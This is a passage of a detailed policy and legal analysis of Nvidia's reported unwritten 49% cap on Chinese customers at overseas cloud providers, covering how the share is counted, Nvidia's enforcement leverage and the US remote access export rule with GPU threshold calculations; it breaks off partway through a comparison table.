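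Counting by end user can also lower the Chinese share. Tencent may eventually rent out some of its Oracle capacity through its own cloud business. If an Indonesian retailer rented 1,000 GPUs this way, they would count as Chinese by direct customer but Indonesian by end user. A cautious provider would still count them as Chinese, because Tencent controls who gets them and could use them for its own models once the retailer leaves.

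Someone also has to decide which company in the chain counts as the customer. The sensible choice is the one that runs its own programs on the GPUs. Counting the people who use the resulting app or chatbot would be impossible and would show little about who controls the computing power. The origin of the model shouldn't matter either. A Singaporean bank that runs Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen model on rented GPUs is still a Singaporean customer.

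According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the remote access rule covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies. The words "or for" seem intended to cover computing power provided through an intermediary. Nvidia's instruction, as the press reported it, contains nothing comparable. A provider that relied on this gap would still be taking a risk, because using a reseller whose tenants are mostly Chinese is an obvious way around the cap, and Nvidia's sales staff will know the resellers in their region.

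The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule for H200-class chips is more detailed. The exporter must give the bureau a list of intended remote users who would rent the chips as raw computing power. The list covers users located or headquartered in China or any of seven other places, and users whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. Location alone is enough, so Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary would count. The exporter must get the names from the buyer or anyone else in the deal who knows them. Nobody has reported Nvidia demanding this much detail about a reseller's users for its cap.

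### The records a provider would need

On the loosest reading of the cap, a provider counts revenue from all its services under new contracts, across its whole group and over a full year, and classes customers by where they are registered. Most of the evidence is already in its accounts. The provider needs a note of when Nvidia first mentioned the cap, a dated list of the contracts signed since then, the year's revenue from each, and a company register extract for each customer. The note is most likely to be missing, since Nvidia gave the instruction orally. Emailing Nvidia a summary of the conversation the same day would give the provider a dated record to use later.

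The strictest reading is harder to prepare for, because it differs from one provider to the next. Revenue is the strict measure for a provider whose Chinese tenants pay a premium, and GPUs are for one that gives them a discount. A provider that wants to be safe has to calculate its share in several ways, at each site and for the whole company, and keep the highest result below 49%. For that it needs:

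- an inventory of its GPUs by model and site, including those without a tenant
- logs of which customer held which GPUs, and for how many hours
- every lease with its signing date, length, price and later extensions
- a chart of each customer's owners up to the ultimate parent, with evidence of where that parent has its headquarters
- the same information from every reseller about its own customers, and a right to check it

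The customer lists that Nvidia now asks for, as Faisal describes them, fall between the two. A name and a capacity figure are enough to estimate a rough share of GPUs. But they don't show who owns the customer, and the capacity figure is a forecast that may differ from actual use.

The January rule is a reasonable model for the ownership and reseller records. It requires the exporter to submit a description of the buyer's procedures for checking customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security may verify the exporter's certifications by any method it thinks fit. US export rules also generally require companies to keep records for five years. The same period would suit the cap, since a dispute over whether a lease was new could easily come up near the end of a five-year term.

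Resellers are the most likely to refuse to disclose their customers, because their customer list is their main asset and the provider could use it to approach those customers directly. An independent auditor could review the list and report only the Chinese share. If a reseller refuses that too, the provider can count everything the reseller rents as Chinese. This may overstate the Chinese share, but it ensures that the reseller's undisclosed customers can't make the true share higher than the figure the provider gives Nvidia.

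## How Nvidia passes on the cap and polices it

According to Stan, Nvidia's sales force and regional teams tell cloud providers about the cap by word of mouth. InternetUA adds that the same departments monitor compliance. No other summary of the Financial Times article mentions this monitoring, and a translator could have mistaken a remark about who was handling the instruction for one about who checks compliance. The claim is still plausible, because sales staff already know a partner's orders, its sites and usually its biggest tenants.

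If Nvidia's salespeople do monitor the cap, they have mixed incentives. A salesperson who finds that a partner's Chinese share is 55% can report a good customer or accept a way of counting that puts the partner within the cap. Such a method is nearly always available because the 49% has no written definition.

### Why a partner would follow an unwritten rule

The reported penalty for exceeding the cap is that Nvidia will refuse to sell to the partner. Faisal attributes this threat to Nvidia but cites no statement, and Nvidia confirmed nothing to AFP, so the attribution is probably a loose version of what journalists had reported. To enforce the cap in court, Nvidia would need to show that the partner had broken a contract term, and nobody has reported such a term. Nvidia doesn't need to sue, though, if it can fill other customers' orders before the partner's next one.

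In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described how the company allocates chips. According to a summary on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, Nvidia looks at each customer's demand forecast and purchase orders, checks whether the data centre is ready, then fills orders in the sequence they arrived. Customers whose data centres aren't finished may get lower priority. Huang denied that chips go to the highest bidder and said that Nvidia does not raise a quoted price when demand rises.

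Nvidia has more room to punish partners than a strict queue would allow, because it decides which forecasts to believe and which data centres count as ready. If it doubts either, the partner moves back in the queue. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang has always kept a close eye on how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud customers.

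A place in the queue for chips was valuable for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* identifies chip production as the main limit on the growth of AI computing by early 2026, ahead of data-centre space. Few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted full payment in advance. A neocloud could rent out chips as soon as it had them, so every month of delay cost it a month of income.

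A rough calculation shows when the threat would deter a neocloud from breaking the cap. Suppose a neocloud gets 10,000 new B300s and a Chinese tenant wants 6,000 of them, 1,100 more than the 49% cap allows. Faisal gives the late-November rental price of a B300 as $7.19 an hour. If nobody else would rent the extra 1,100 GPUs, obeying the cap costs the neocloud about $69 million a year in rent. If Nvidia responds to a breach by delivering the next 10,000 GPUs three months late, the neocloud loses up to $155 million. Before running costs, the neocloud is better off obeying if it puts the chance of detection and punishment above about 45%.

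If other customers would take the 1,100 GPUs at a 10% discount, obeying the cap costs only $7 million, and a 5% chance of punishment is enough to make a provider comply. So the cap is easy to enforce against providers with plenty of demand from other customers. It is hard to enforce against providers like the Singapore company quoted by the Financial Times, which complained that non-Chinese customers are difficult to find.

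In 1980, the economist Lester Telser called this kind of arrangement a self-enforcing agreement. Each side complies only while it expects to gain more from future dealings than from breaking the agreement.

Nvidia also has financial influence over many neoclouds. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for them. Faisal reports that Nvidia has disclosed up to $32 billion of potential purchasing commitments to neoclouds, which take effect only if the operator secures financing, installs the hardware and wins Nvidia's approval. Nvidia presumably designed these terms to limit its own losses, but a neocloud that needs Nvidia's approval to satisfy its lenders is unlikely to argue about a few percentage points of Chinese business.

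This leverage depends on scarcity, which may be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A partner that can buy servers elsewhere has less reason to fear losing its place in Nvidia's queue, at least while the surplus lasts.

### The list of approved buyers

Several of Nvidia's checks on its customers predate reports of the cap. The broadest is a "white list" of approved buyers in Asia, which the Financial Times reported in July 2026, citing three people. The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, a Reuters summary, says Nvidia stepped up its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan over several months. More than half of its previous customers, especially neoclouds, failed the first review and came off the list. They can reapply after making changes.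 Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

The checks were fairly thorough, with Nvidia's staff visiting data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing end users. The US Commerce Department oversaw the checks and backed them politically. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* explains that Nvidia wanted to exclude shell companies that existed only to forward its chips to China. Huang had said in May, after Taiwan began its own operations against smugglers, "We insist our partners are compliant".

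Nvidia made the list to stop smuggling, and nothing suggests that a partner's share of Chinese tenants affected whether it passed. A neocloud that rented every GPU to Chinese companies could in principle have qualified, as long as the GPUs stayed where they were. But an inspector who reads the leases and talks to the end users learns most of what they need to estimate the Chinese share. If Nvidia kept notes from its inspections, it could use them to start policing the cap in the three countries it reviewed.

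The list may also have helped create the problem the cap addresses. ServerNews reports that the stricter checks reduced smuggling and pushed Chinese companies towards renting from foreign clouds. At the same time, fewer Asian providers could buy new chips. More Chinese demand was therefore going to fewer approved providers, which would raise the Chinese share at each. Nvidia may have had this in mind when it chose the cap. The order of events fits that explanation, but it is a guess.

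The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* notes that Nvidia has not published its criteria for readmission, and that an honest operator in Malaysia or Singapore might fail because of one shareholder it can't easily explain. The Financial Times did not say how many companies remain on the list. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a provider is on it, and a provider's claim to be approved shows, at best, only that Nvidia doesn't suspect it of smuggling.

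### Customer lists and late data centres

In late November, The Information reported that neoclouds must now give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before Nvidia allocates chips. Faisal's summary of the report gives no title, but the original is probably The Information's newsletter on the mystery of chip allocation. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

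Of the reported tools, this one suits the cap best. Nvidia can add up the capacity meant for Chinese companies and refuse the order before any chips ship, when refusing is easiest. It also sees every neocloud's list. If ByteDance appears on four of them for the same 10,000 GPUs, Nvidia can notice the duplication, which none of the four neoclouds could do alone.

But nobody has reported that Nvidia introduced the lists for the cap, and it had at least two other reasons to want them. Faisal connects them with export controls, since the remote access rule had taken effect less than two weeks earlier. The Information's newsletter mentions growing concern about a possible glut of AI chips in 2027, which would make it important for Nvidia to know whether a neocloud already has customers or is ordering chips in the hope of finding them. A list of names and quantities helps with both. The timing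 also makes a link with the cap less likely, because Nvidia had already been telling partners about the 49% limit for weeks or months.

Faisal adds that Nvidia can reclaim chips if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. The wording suggests this applies to chips not yet installed, which are much easier to move to another customer than servers already running. There is no report of Nvidia removing running servers. The purpose is evidently to keep scarce chips from sitting in warehouses. Since construction delays are common, Nvidia could still use the power selectively by acting on one partner's delay and overlooking another's, though there is no evidence that it has.

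Under an earlier programme, the AI Compute Partnership, launched in July 2026, Nvidia promises to rent capacity in newly built data centres and guarantees them a minimum revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Nvidia had told some cloud providers in the programme to lease only to customers it had approved, a requirement that goes further than the cap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, the newspaper also reported that Nvidia had paused some deals, partly because partners resented its attempts to influence their operations and partly because people inside Nvidia worried about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia denied the pause and said that the programme was "still in place", but its denial did not address the claim about approved tenants.

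Nvidia was taking on part of the financial risk in those deals, so it had a commercial reason to care who the tenants were. But the cap reportedly applies to partners whether or not Nvidia supports them financially. Still, the August report makes the cap easier to believe, since it shows Nvidia trying to choose its customers' customers a few months earlier.

### Location tracking

On 30 November Nvidia publicly announced a new requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that neoclouds outside the United States will have to run Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia tool, to help combat smuggling and diversion. The Chinese business magazine Caixin explains that the tool lets customers verify a chip's identity and location when BIS audits them. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds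 that Nvidia will send inspectors to check sites.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) finds no start date in the announcement. It cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but it doesn't help enforce the cap, because a GPU in Malaysia stays in the same place whether a local bank or ByteDance rents it.

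*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia also created a post for a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board. If the chief's office also took over enforcement of the cap, that would mostly remove the conflict of interest in having sales staff police it. Nvidia hasn't said it will make this change, and announcing it would mean admitting that the cap exists.

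### No known penalties

No partner is publicly known to have lost chips, money or its approved status for exceeding the cap. The companies that Nvidia removed from the white list failed anti-smuggling checks, months before the first report of the 49% cap.

This is only weak evidence that Nvidia doesn't enforce the cap. The instruction covers new contracts, so partners have had little time to break it, and a partner that lost its place in the queue would probably not want its lenders to know. The partner might not even know why it lost its place, because Nvidia can blame a late delivery on a shortage or an unfinished building, and either explanation might be true.

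Events since then have made any penalty even harder to spot. Stan reports that some sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse neoclouds with any Chinese tenants. Nvidia has also reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), so a Malaysian provider that receives no shipments in December can't conclude that Nvidia thinks it has exceeded the 49% cap.

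### What Megaspeed shows about Nvidia's checks

Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud that became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, is the best public test of how well Nvidia knows its partners. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms get around export controls, and that the Singapore police were also looking into the company. Megaspeed had by then bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. It said it complied with the law.

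Nvidia said it had conducted its own inquiry, sent staff to several sites of its customer Megaspeed, and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. It described Megaspeed's business as a type of commercial cloud that US rules allowed.

The official investigations had apparently not settled the matter by November 2026, when Bloomberg reported on the Blackwell chips in the Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. That report does not prove that the chips came from Megaspeed, or that they were missing from the sites Nvidia's staff visited. They could have reached Shanghai through another seller, or after the visits.

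Even so, the case reflects badly on the original vetting. Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation suggests that nobody looked closely at a company with no record. The 2025 visits are a harder test, because Nvidia made them after serious allegations and knew what to look for. If any of the Shanghai chips turn out to have come from Megaspeed's stock, either the visits missed the diversion or it happened afterwards and nobody at Nvidia noticed. A visit can confirm that servers are in a hall on a given day, but to rule out diversion, inspectors would have to match serial numbers against every shipment and check again later.

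Most of this concerns where the chips are, which the cap doesn't regulate. Megaspeed's business with Chinese companies was no secret, and Nvidia argued that such business was legal. But an inspector measuring the cap would depend even more on the provider's disclosures, because a physical inspection can reveal missing servers but not a Chinese tenant renting through a Singaporean reseller. If Nvidia had trouble establishing where its largest regional customer's chips were, its estimate of a small neocloud's Chinese share is unlikely to be much better than the neocloud's own figure.

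### Reasons for leaving the cap unwritten

Nvidia has never explained why it would give this instruction orally, so any account of its motives is inference. It can publish written rules, as it did with Fleet Intelligence.

Nvidia's most likely reason for keeping the cap unwritten seems to be flexibility. It was giving the instruction while Congress and BIS were working on their own limits, and it could not be sure what they would require. It can change a spoken rule with a few phone calls, or relax it for a partner that is building a large site and expects European tenants later. A written policy would have needed revision within weeks, when the remote access rule arrived.

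Deniability was probably another reason to leave the cap unwritten. Without a document, Nvidia could answer AFP with general remarks about American infrastructure and leave open whether the cap existed. Nvidia sells to cloud companies that rent its chips to Chinese customers, answers to the US government and wants to sell more in China, so any clear statement would annoy somebody. The approach only partly worked, because at least five people described the instruction to a newspaper.

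US antitrust law may be another reason the cap is unwritten, since the Wall Street Journal reported antitrust worries inside Nvidia. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer with no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly may announce the terms on which it will deal and refuse to sell to anyone who ignores them. Unlike such a refusal, which is the manufacturer's own decision, a contract clause is an agreement, and a court could examine its effect on competition. Later rulings also find an agreement when a manufacturer seeks and gets a buyer's promise to comply. Nvidia would therefore have some reason to state the cap but leave it out of its contracts. Demanding that partners certify their Chinese share would weaken that legal position, which might be why nobody has reported such certificates. However, *Colgate* protects written announcements as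 well as spoken ones, so it explains the absence of a contract clause better than the absence of a memo.

### China's conditions on the Mellanox purchase

Chinese competition law gives Nvidia a more specific reason for caution. In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of the networking equipment that connects GPUs in a data centre, for about $7 billion. China's State Administration for Market Regulation approved the deal that April with conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying its GPU accelerators and Mellanox's equipment to the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It also could not force customers to buy the two together, or treat those who bought them separately worse on price, functions or service. The conditions were to last at least six years, so Nvidia may have been able to seek release from them since April 2026.

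The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the Anti-Monopoly Law and the Mellanox conditions, but did not say how. It said it would investigate further. Nvidia replied that it followed the law in all respects. A headline on the payments news site PYMNTS linked the announcement to the US-China trade talks then under way, and many observers saw it as a bargaining move. That November the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. If China kept to this, Nvidia was out of immediate danger, but it had learned that the regulator could easily reopen the matter.

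The cap probably does not breach the Mellanox conditions, because they cover what Nvidia supplies to the Chinese market and the cap restricts what a Malaysian or Norwegian company does with chips it has already bought. Nvidia could also argue that US law stops it from selling its best chips in China on any terms. But a Chinese regulator that wanted a case could probably build one. The cap treats customers worse solely because they are Chinese, which is discrimination in the ordinary sense of the word, and the Anti-Monopoly Law also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition inside China. Fines for abusing a dominant position run from 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales.

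Besides competition law, Nvidia also faces a risk under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out a foreign state's discriminatory measures against them. A written policy that gave US export controls as its reason would be useful evidence in such a suit.

Keeping the cap oral makes it harder to prove but doesn't make it lawful, because these laws also apply to unwritten conduct. Chinese officials could ask Tencent or ByteDance which cloud providers had turned them away and what reason they gave. Fear of Beijing is therefore a plausible motive for not writing the cap down, though a careful lawyer would not have relied on that for protection. Mao Ning appealed to "non-discriminatory" principles in November, and the Mellanox conditions use the same word, but Chinese officials use it about nearly every trade restriction.

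### What the missing document costs

Partners bear most of the burden of this arrangement, first because Nvidia can treat them unevenly. The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* describes how much of Nvidia's sales now come from a handful of buyers, some of which may cut their purchases over time. Nvidia can make a small neocloud wait three months with little effect on its own results. Doing the same to one of its largest customers would hurt those results and might send the customer to a rival. Because the rule is only spoken, Nvidia can treat the two differently without having to justify it, and a neocloud can't find out whether its bigger competitor was told the same cap.

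A partner that thinks Nvidia has miscounted also has no known way to appeal. Companies that fail the white-list review can reapply, even if they have to guess at the criteria. But a provider may never learn that Nvidia has judged it to be over the cap, and complaining to the salesperson who made that judgment could damage the relationship its next order depends on.

A provider also cannot prove that it complies. A bank considering a loan to a neocloud might ask whether Nvidia will keep supplying it, and the neocloud can offer only its own calculation of its Chinese customers' share and its memory of what Nvidia asked for. Nvidia has a similar problem in Washington. If it hoped the cap would show lawmakers that the industry could restrain itself, it has no written policy or compliance figures to give them.

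Outsiders cannot reliably tell from regular Nvidia deliveries whether a provider is complying with the cap. The deliveries could mean that the provider is within 49%, that its salesperson counts generously, or that Nvidia has never asked.

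## Checking a provider against US export law

Nvidia's 49% cap limits the share of a cloud provider's business that comes from Chinese customers, while the US remote access rule limits an amount of computing power. Whether a provider is within the cap or well over it therefore doesn't determine whether it needs a US licence, and anyone checking a provider has to calculate both the share and the computing power.

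### No legal source for the 49%

When the Financial Times reported the cap on 3 November 2026, no US rule limited the share of a cloud provider's business that could come from Chinese customers. Two rules contained percentages that a reader could mistake for the source of Nvidia's 49% figure.

BIS's January 2026 limit on exports of H200-class chips to China does not apply to a provider in Malaysia that keeps its chips and rents them out.

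The other is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* let large cloud providers apply for a vetted status that would have allowed them to build data centres abroad more freely. Providers with this status had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and its closest partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. These percentages applied to the location of the chips, regardless of who rented them. They had not been formally repealed as of 3 November, though BIS never enforced them.

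US export rules did not limit renting as such. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The remote access rule was also unfinished about a week after the cap became public, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which cites two people familiar with the process. Even the published rule contains no percentage that Nvidia could have copied, so the 49% figure seems to be Nvidia's own.

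### How the rule reaches a rented chip

BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI" because an executive order changed the government's term.

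The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section, 744.24, to the US export regulations. The section requires a licence for supplying advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It does not require a licence for renting out computing power.

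The regulations cover three ways of supplying a chip. An export sends it out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or its use within one foreign country. In-country transfers matter most for a cloud provider, because a GPU that has been in the same Malaysian data center for two years can be "transferred" without moving if the provider starts using it to serve ByteDance. This lets BIS regulate cloud services while still holding that renting out computing power is not itself an export, so Wiley describes BIS's old position as narrowed but not entirely overturned.

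US rules extend to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, even if a Taiwanese factory made the chip or a Taiwanese company built the server. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept this reach worldwide. For many other goods, BIS ignores a small share of American content in a foreign product, but it makes no such allowance for these chips, so a covered chip stays covered inside any machine. The rule applies to a technical class of chips and the computers that contain them, regardless of who designed the chips, so it covers AMD's comparable GPUs as well as Nvidia's.

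The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", but it seems to leave out those in the United States. A chip that an American cloud company buys and uses in Texas is never exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so nobody needs a licence for it under section 744.24. Chinese companies could apparently keep renting computing power in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed, has closing that route as one of its aims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as a way to clarify that export controls cover some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States.

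### Who applies, and what counts as knowledge

For new chips, the supplier has to get the licence. If a server maker in Taiwan ships Nvidia servers to a neocloud in Norway, it needs a licence if it knows the neocloud will use them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The neocloud doesn't apply for the licence itself, but it can't get the servers until the server maker has one.

The export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. It includes being certain of a fact and being aware of a high probability that the fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. A server maker could easily have "knowledge" if it reads in the press that a neocloud's main customer is ByteDance, then ships 5,000 GPUs without asking who will use them.

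BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to check their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies, so suppliers can't protect themselves by staying ignorant. This probably explains much of Nvidia's recent interest in its partners' customer lists, since a list showing a Chinese tenant with a large quantity of chips gives Nvidia knowledge under the export rules.

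The figures a provider reports to show that it is within the cap can also be evidence that its next delivery needs a licence. For example, if a neocloud with one data centre of 10,000 H100s reports to Nvidia that Chinese customers rent 45% of its GPUs, it shows that it is within the cap but also discloses that it serves Chinese companies far above the legal threshold.

### The threshold in GPUs

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 TPP. The standard server version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying that by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. This matches the roughly 15,800 implied by Rhodium Group's figures for the AI Diffusion Rule. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, but a 758th would exceed the threshold.

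Newer chips use up the allowance faster. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP about 36,000, so 334 B200s exceed the allowance. Nvidia's large Blackwell racks hold 72 GPUs each, so a provider could rent out at most four of them to Chinese companies.

This threshold is low compared with the leases journalists have found. Spring's 2,000 or so B200s in Norway total about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia would total about 83 million if they are all B200s. Tencent's 100,000 chips from Oracle would total about 130 times the threshold even if they were all H100s, though they are spread over several data centres. Journalists would probably not have reported a lease small enough to fall below the threshold.

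The threshold applies to the computing power Chinese companies can use, not the data centre's total. A site with 100,000 GPUs that rents 50 of them to a start-up in Shanghai is far below it. TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental doesn't matter. A Chinese company that uses 700 H100s for a whole year stays under 12,000,000 TPP, while one that rents 1,000 for an afternoon appears to exceed it.

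### Whether several Chinese customers count together

Suppose four unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre. Each has access to 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold, but together they have 25.3 million. The wording doesn't make clear whether BIS would count the four together, and so whether the provider's suppliers need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's wording leaves unclear whether the new control applies to each customer separately or to customers combined. The bureau describes the control as covering computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, which suggests testing each customer separately, but it refers to "companies" when discussing later changes of use and existing data centres. The law firms differ in the same way, as Wiley refers to an entity and Morrison Foerster to companies. The word "aggregate"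 in "aggregate TPP" could mean adding up chips, customers or both.

Adding all Chinese customers together seems the likelier reading of the rule, and it is the only safe one until BIS says otherwise, so the calculations below use it. The rule is aimed at data centres that supply a lot of computing power to such customers, and testing each customer separately would let a data centre with thirty medium-sized Chinese tenants escape the rule entirely. There is still a decent argument for separate tests, because BIS wants to prevent the training of advanced models, and four start-ups that don't share their GPUs can't train a larger model than any one of them could alone. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up among the main issues that companies should raise in public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

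### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so a provider can't get under the threshold just by splitting its Chinese customers between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two linked sites, each site provides 7.9 million TPP, but the combined total is 15.8 million, so the rule applies.

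If the sites really are separate, the threshold applies to each one. A company with ten unlinked data centres, each with 1,000 H100s, could rent 490 GPUs at every site to Chinese customers. It would provide them with 7.8 million TPP per site and need no licence under section 744.24. If all 10,000 GPUs were in one building, the 4,900 rented to Chinese customers would provide more than six times the threshold.

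Many ordinary clouds probably meet the definition, since moving customers' work and data between sites is a service they sell. A neocloud that leases each cluster whole, to one customer at one site, can more plausibly claim that its data centres are unlinked. A checker needs to see how the networks are built and whether a customer at one site can use GPUs at another, because the provider's website and accounts won't settle the question.

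### Which customers count

Under the rule, a customer counts as Chinese if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so Spring counts as Chinese despite its Singapore address. The rule also covers customers from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), including Russia, Belarus and Iran. A provider that rents 700 H100s to Chinese companies and 100 to a company from Belarus is at 12.7 million TPP if BIS adds together the chips rented to all covered customers. Under Nvidia's cap, as the press reported it, the Belarusian company would count as a non-Chinese customer.

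Access through an intermediary also counts, because the Bureau of Industry and Security includes "direct or indirect access". If a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 H100s and passes 800 of them on to Chinese companies, those 800 are enough to put the data centre over the threshold. The provider may not know about the Chinese companies, and the question is then whether it should have known.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video an app plays next, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could be large, because recommendation is central to the businesses of ByteDance and Alibaba. It also means that a provider has to know what a Chinese tenant does with its GPUs as well as who the tenant is. The use is hard to verify, because the same GPUs can both rank videos and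 train language models, and a tenant has good commercial reasons not to let the provider monitor its work. No account of Nvidia's cap mentions a similar exemption, so a lease used only for recommendation would presumably still count towards the 49%.

### When a data centre changes its customers

A provider may buy its GPUs for European customers and take on a Chinese one later. In that case the supplier had no reason to get a licence at the time of sale, and the duty to get one falls on the data centre's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. A company that buys a used cluster or takes over a bankrupt neocloud would need its own licence before using the chips to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

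Checking a customer only when the lease is signed is not enough, because later changes, even small ones, can trigger the duty to get a licence. If a data centre provides 700 H100s to Chinese customers and one of them asks for 60 more, the provider has to get a licence before it agrees. A change in a customer's ownership can also matter, even if the lease stays the same. If a Chinese group bought a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s, the start-up's ultimate parent would then be Chinese, and the provider would probably need a licence to go on serving it.

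### The 90 days for existing data centres

Data centres that served Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems remain exempt from the licence requirement.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a provider has to obtain the licence in that time, not just apply for it. US rules generally give the government up to 90 days to decide on an application, so a provider that waited until Christmas to apply may not hear back before the deadline. BIS will decide case by case and has not announced a presumption of approval or refusal.

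A provider that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This probably means BIS would stop it from getting more American chips, for example by putting it on the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods. The wording is unclear on whether a provider that carries on after 17 February also commits a violation and can be fined. A cautious provider would assume so, because serving its Chinese tenants under a new or extended lease could count as a new transfer.

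Nvidia reportedly exempts existing contracts from the cap, so Tencent's five-year lease from Oracle is outside it until the lease expires. Under US law, however, Oracle seems to need a licence within three months to keep providing the chips, unless Tencent uses them only for recommendation or gets no more than 12,000,000 TPP from any one data centre or linked group of data centres. With 100,000 chips, staying within that limit would take well over a hundred unlinked sites.

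### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule applies even to providers with no Chinese customers. Anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling from these countries too high. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia.

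For a provider in Malaysia, this may matter more than the 12,000,000 TPP. A neocloud there that serves only local banks still can't receive new GPUs until its supplier has a licence. The chips already in its racks are unaffected as long as their user and purpose stay the same. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect. It would run out around 19 December.

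Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the five-country requirement. The exemption requires reports, which Stan describes as monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, the chip supplier has to file them. So a server maker can ship GPUs to Oracle's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but Aolani is headquartered in Singapore, so its supplier needs a licence for the new GPUs bound for Aolani's Malaysian site. The requirement doesn't cover the GPUs for Aolani's site in the Philippines, because the Philippines is not one of the five countries.

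This exemption covers only the five-country licences, and American providers are still subject to the restriction on serving Chinese companies. If Oracle wanted to use new chips in Malaysia to serve Tencent above the threshold, its supplier would need a licence under section 744.24, and filing monthly reports would not remove that requirement.

BIS also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for the country in the export control system. A provider could therefore lose access to chips because of what its government or other companies in its country did.

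### The cap and the law side by side

The table below works through four invented providers. Each has one data centre, all its contracts are new, and Nvidia counts GPUs.

| Provider's GPUs | Share rented to Chinese companies | TPP available to them | Within the 49% cap? | Above the legal threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 49% | 77.6 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 B200s | 40% | 14.4 million | Yes | Yes |
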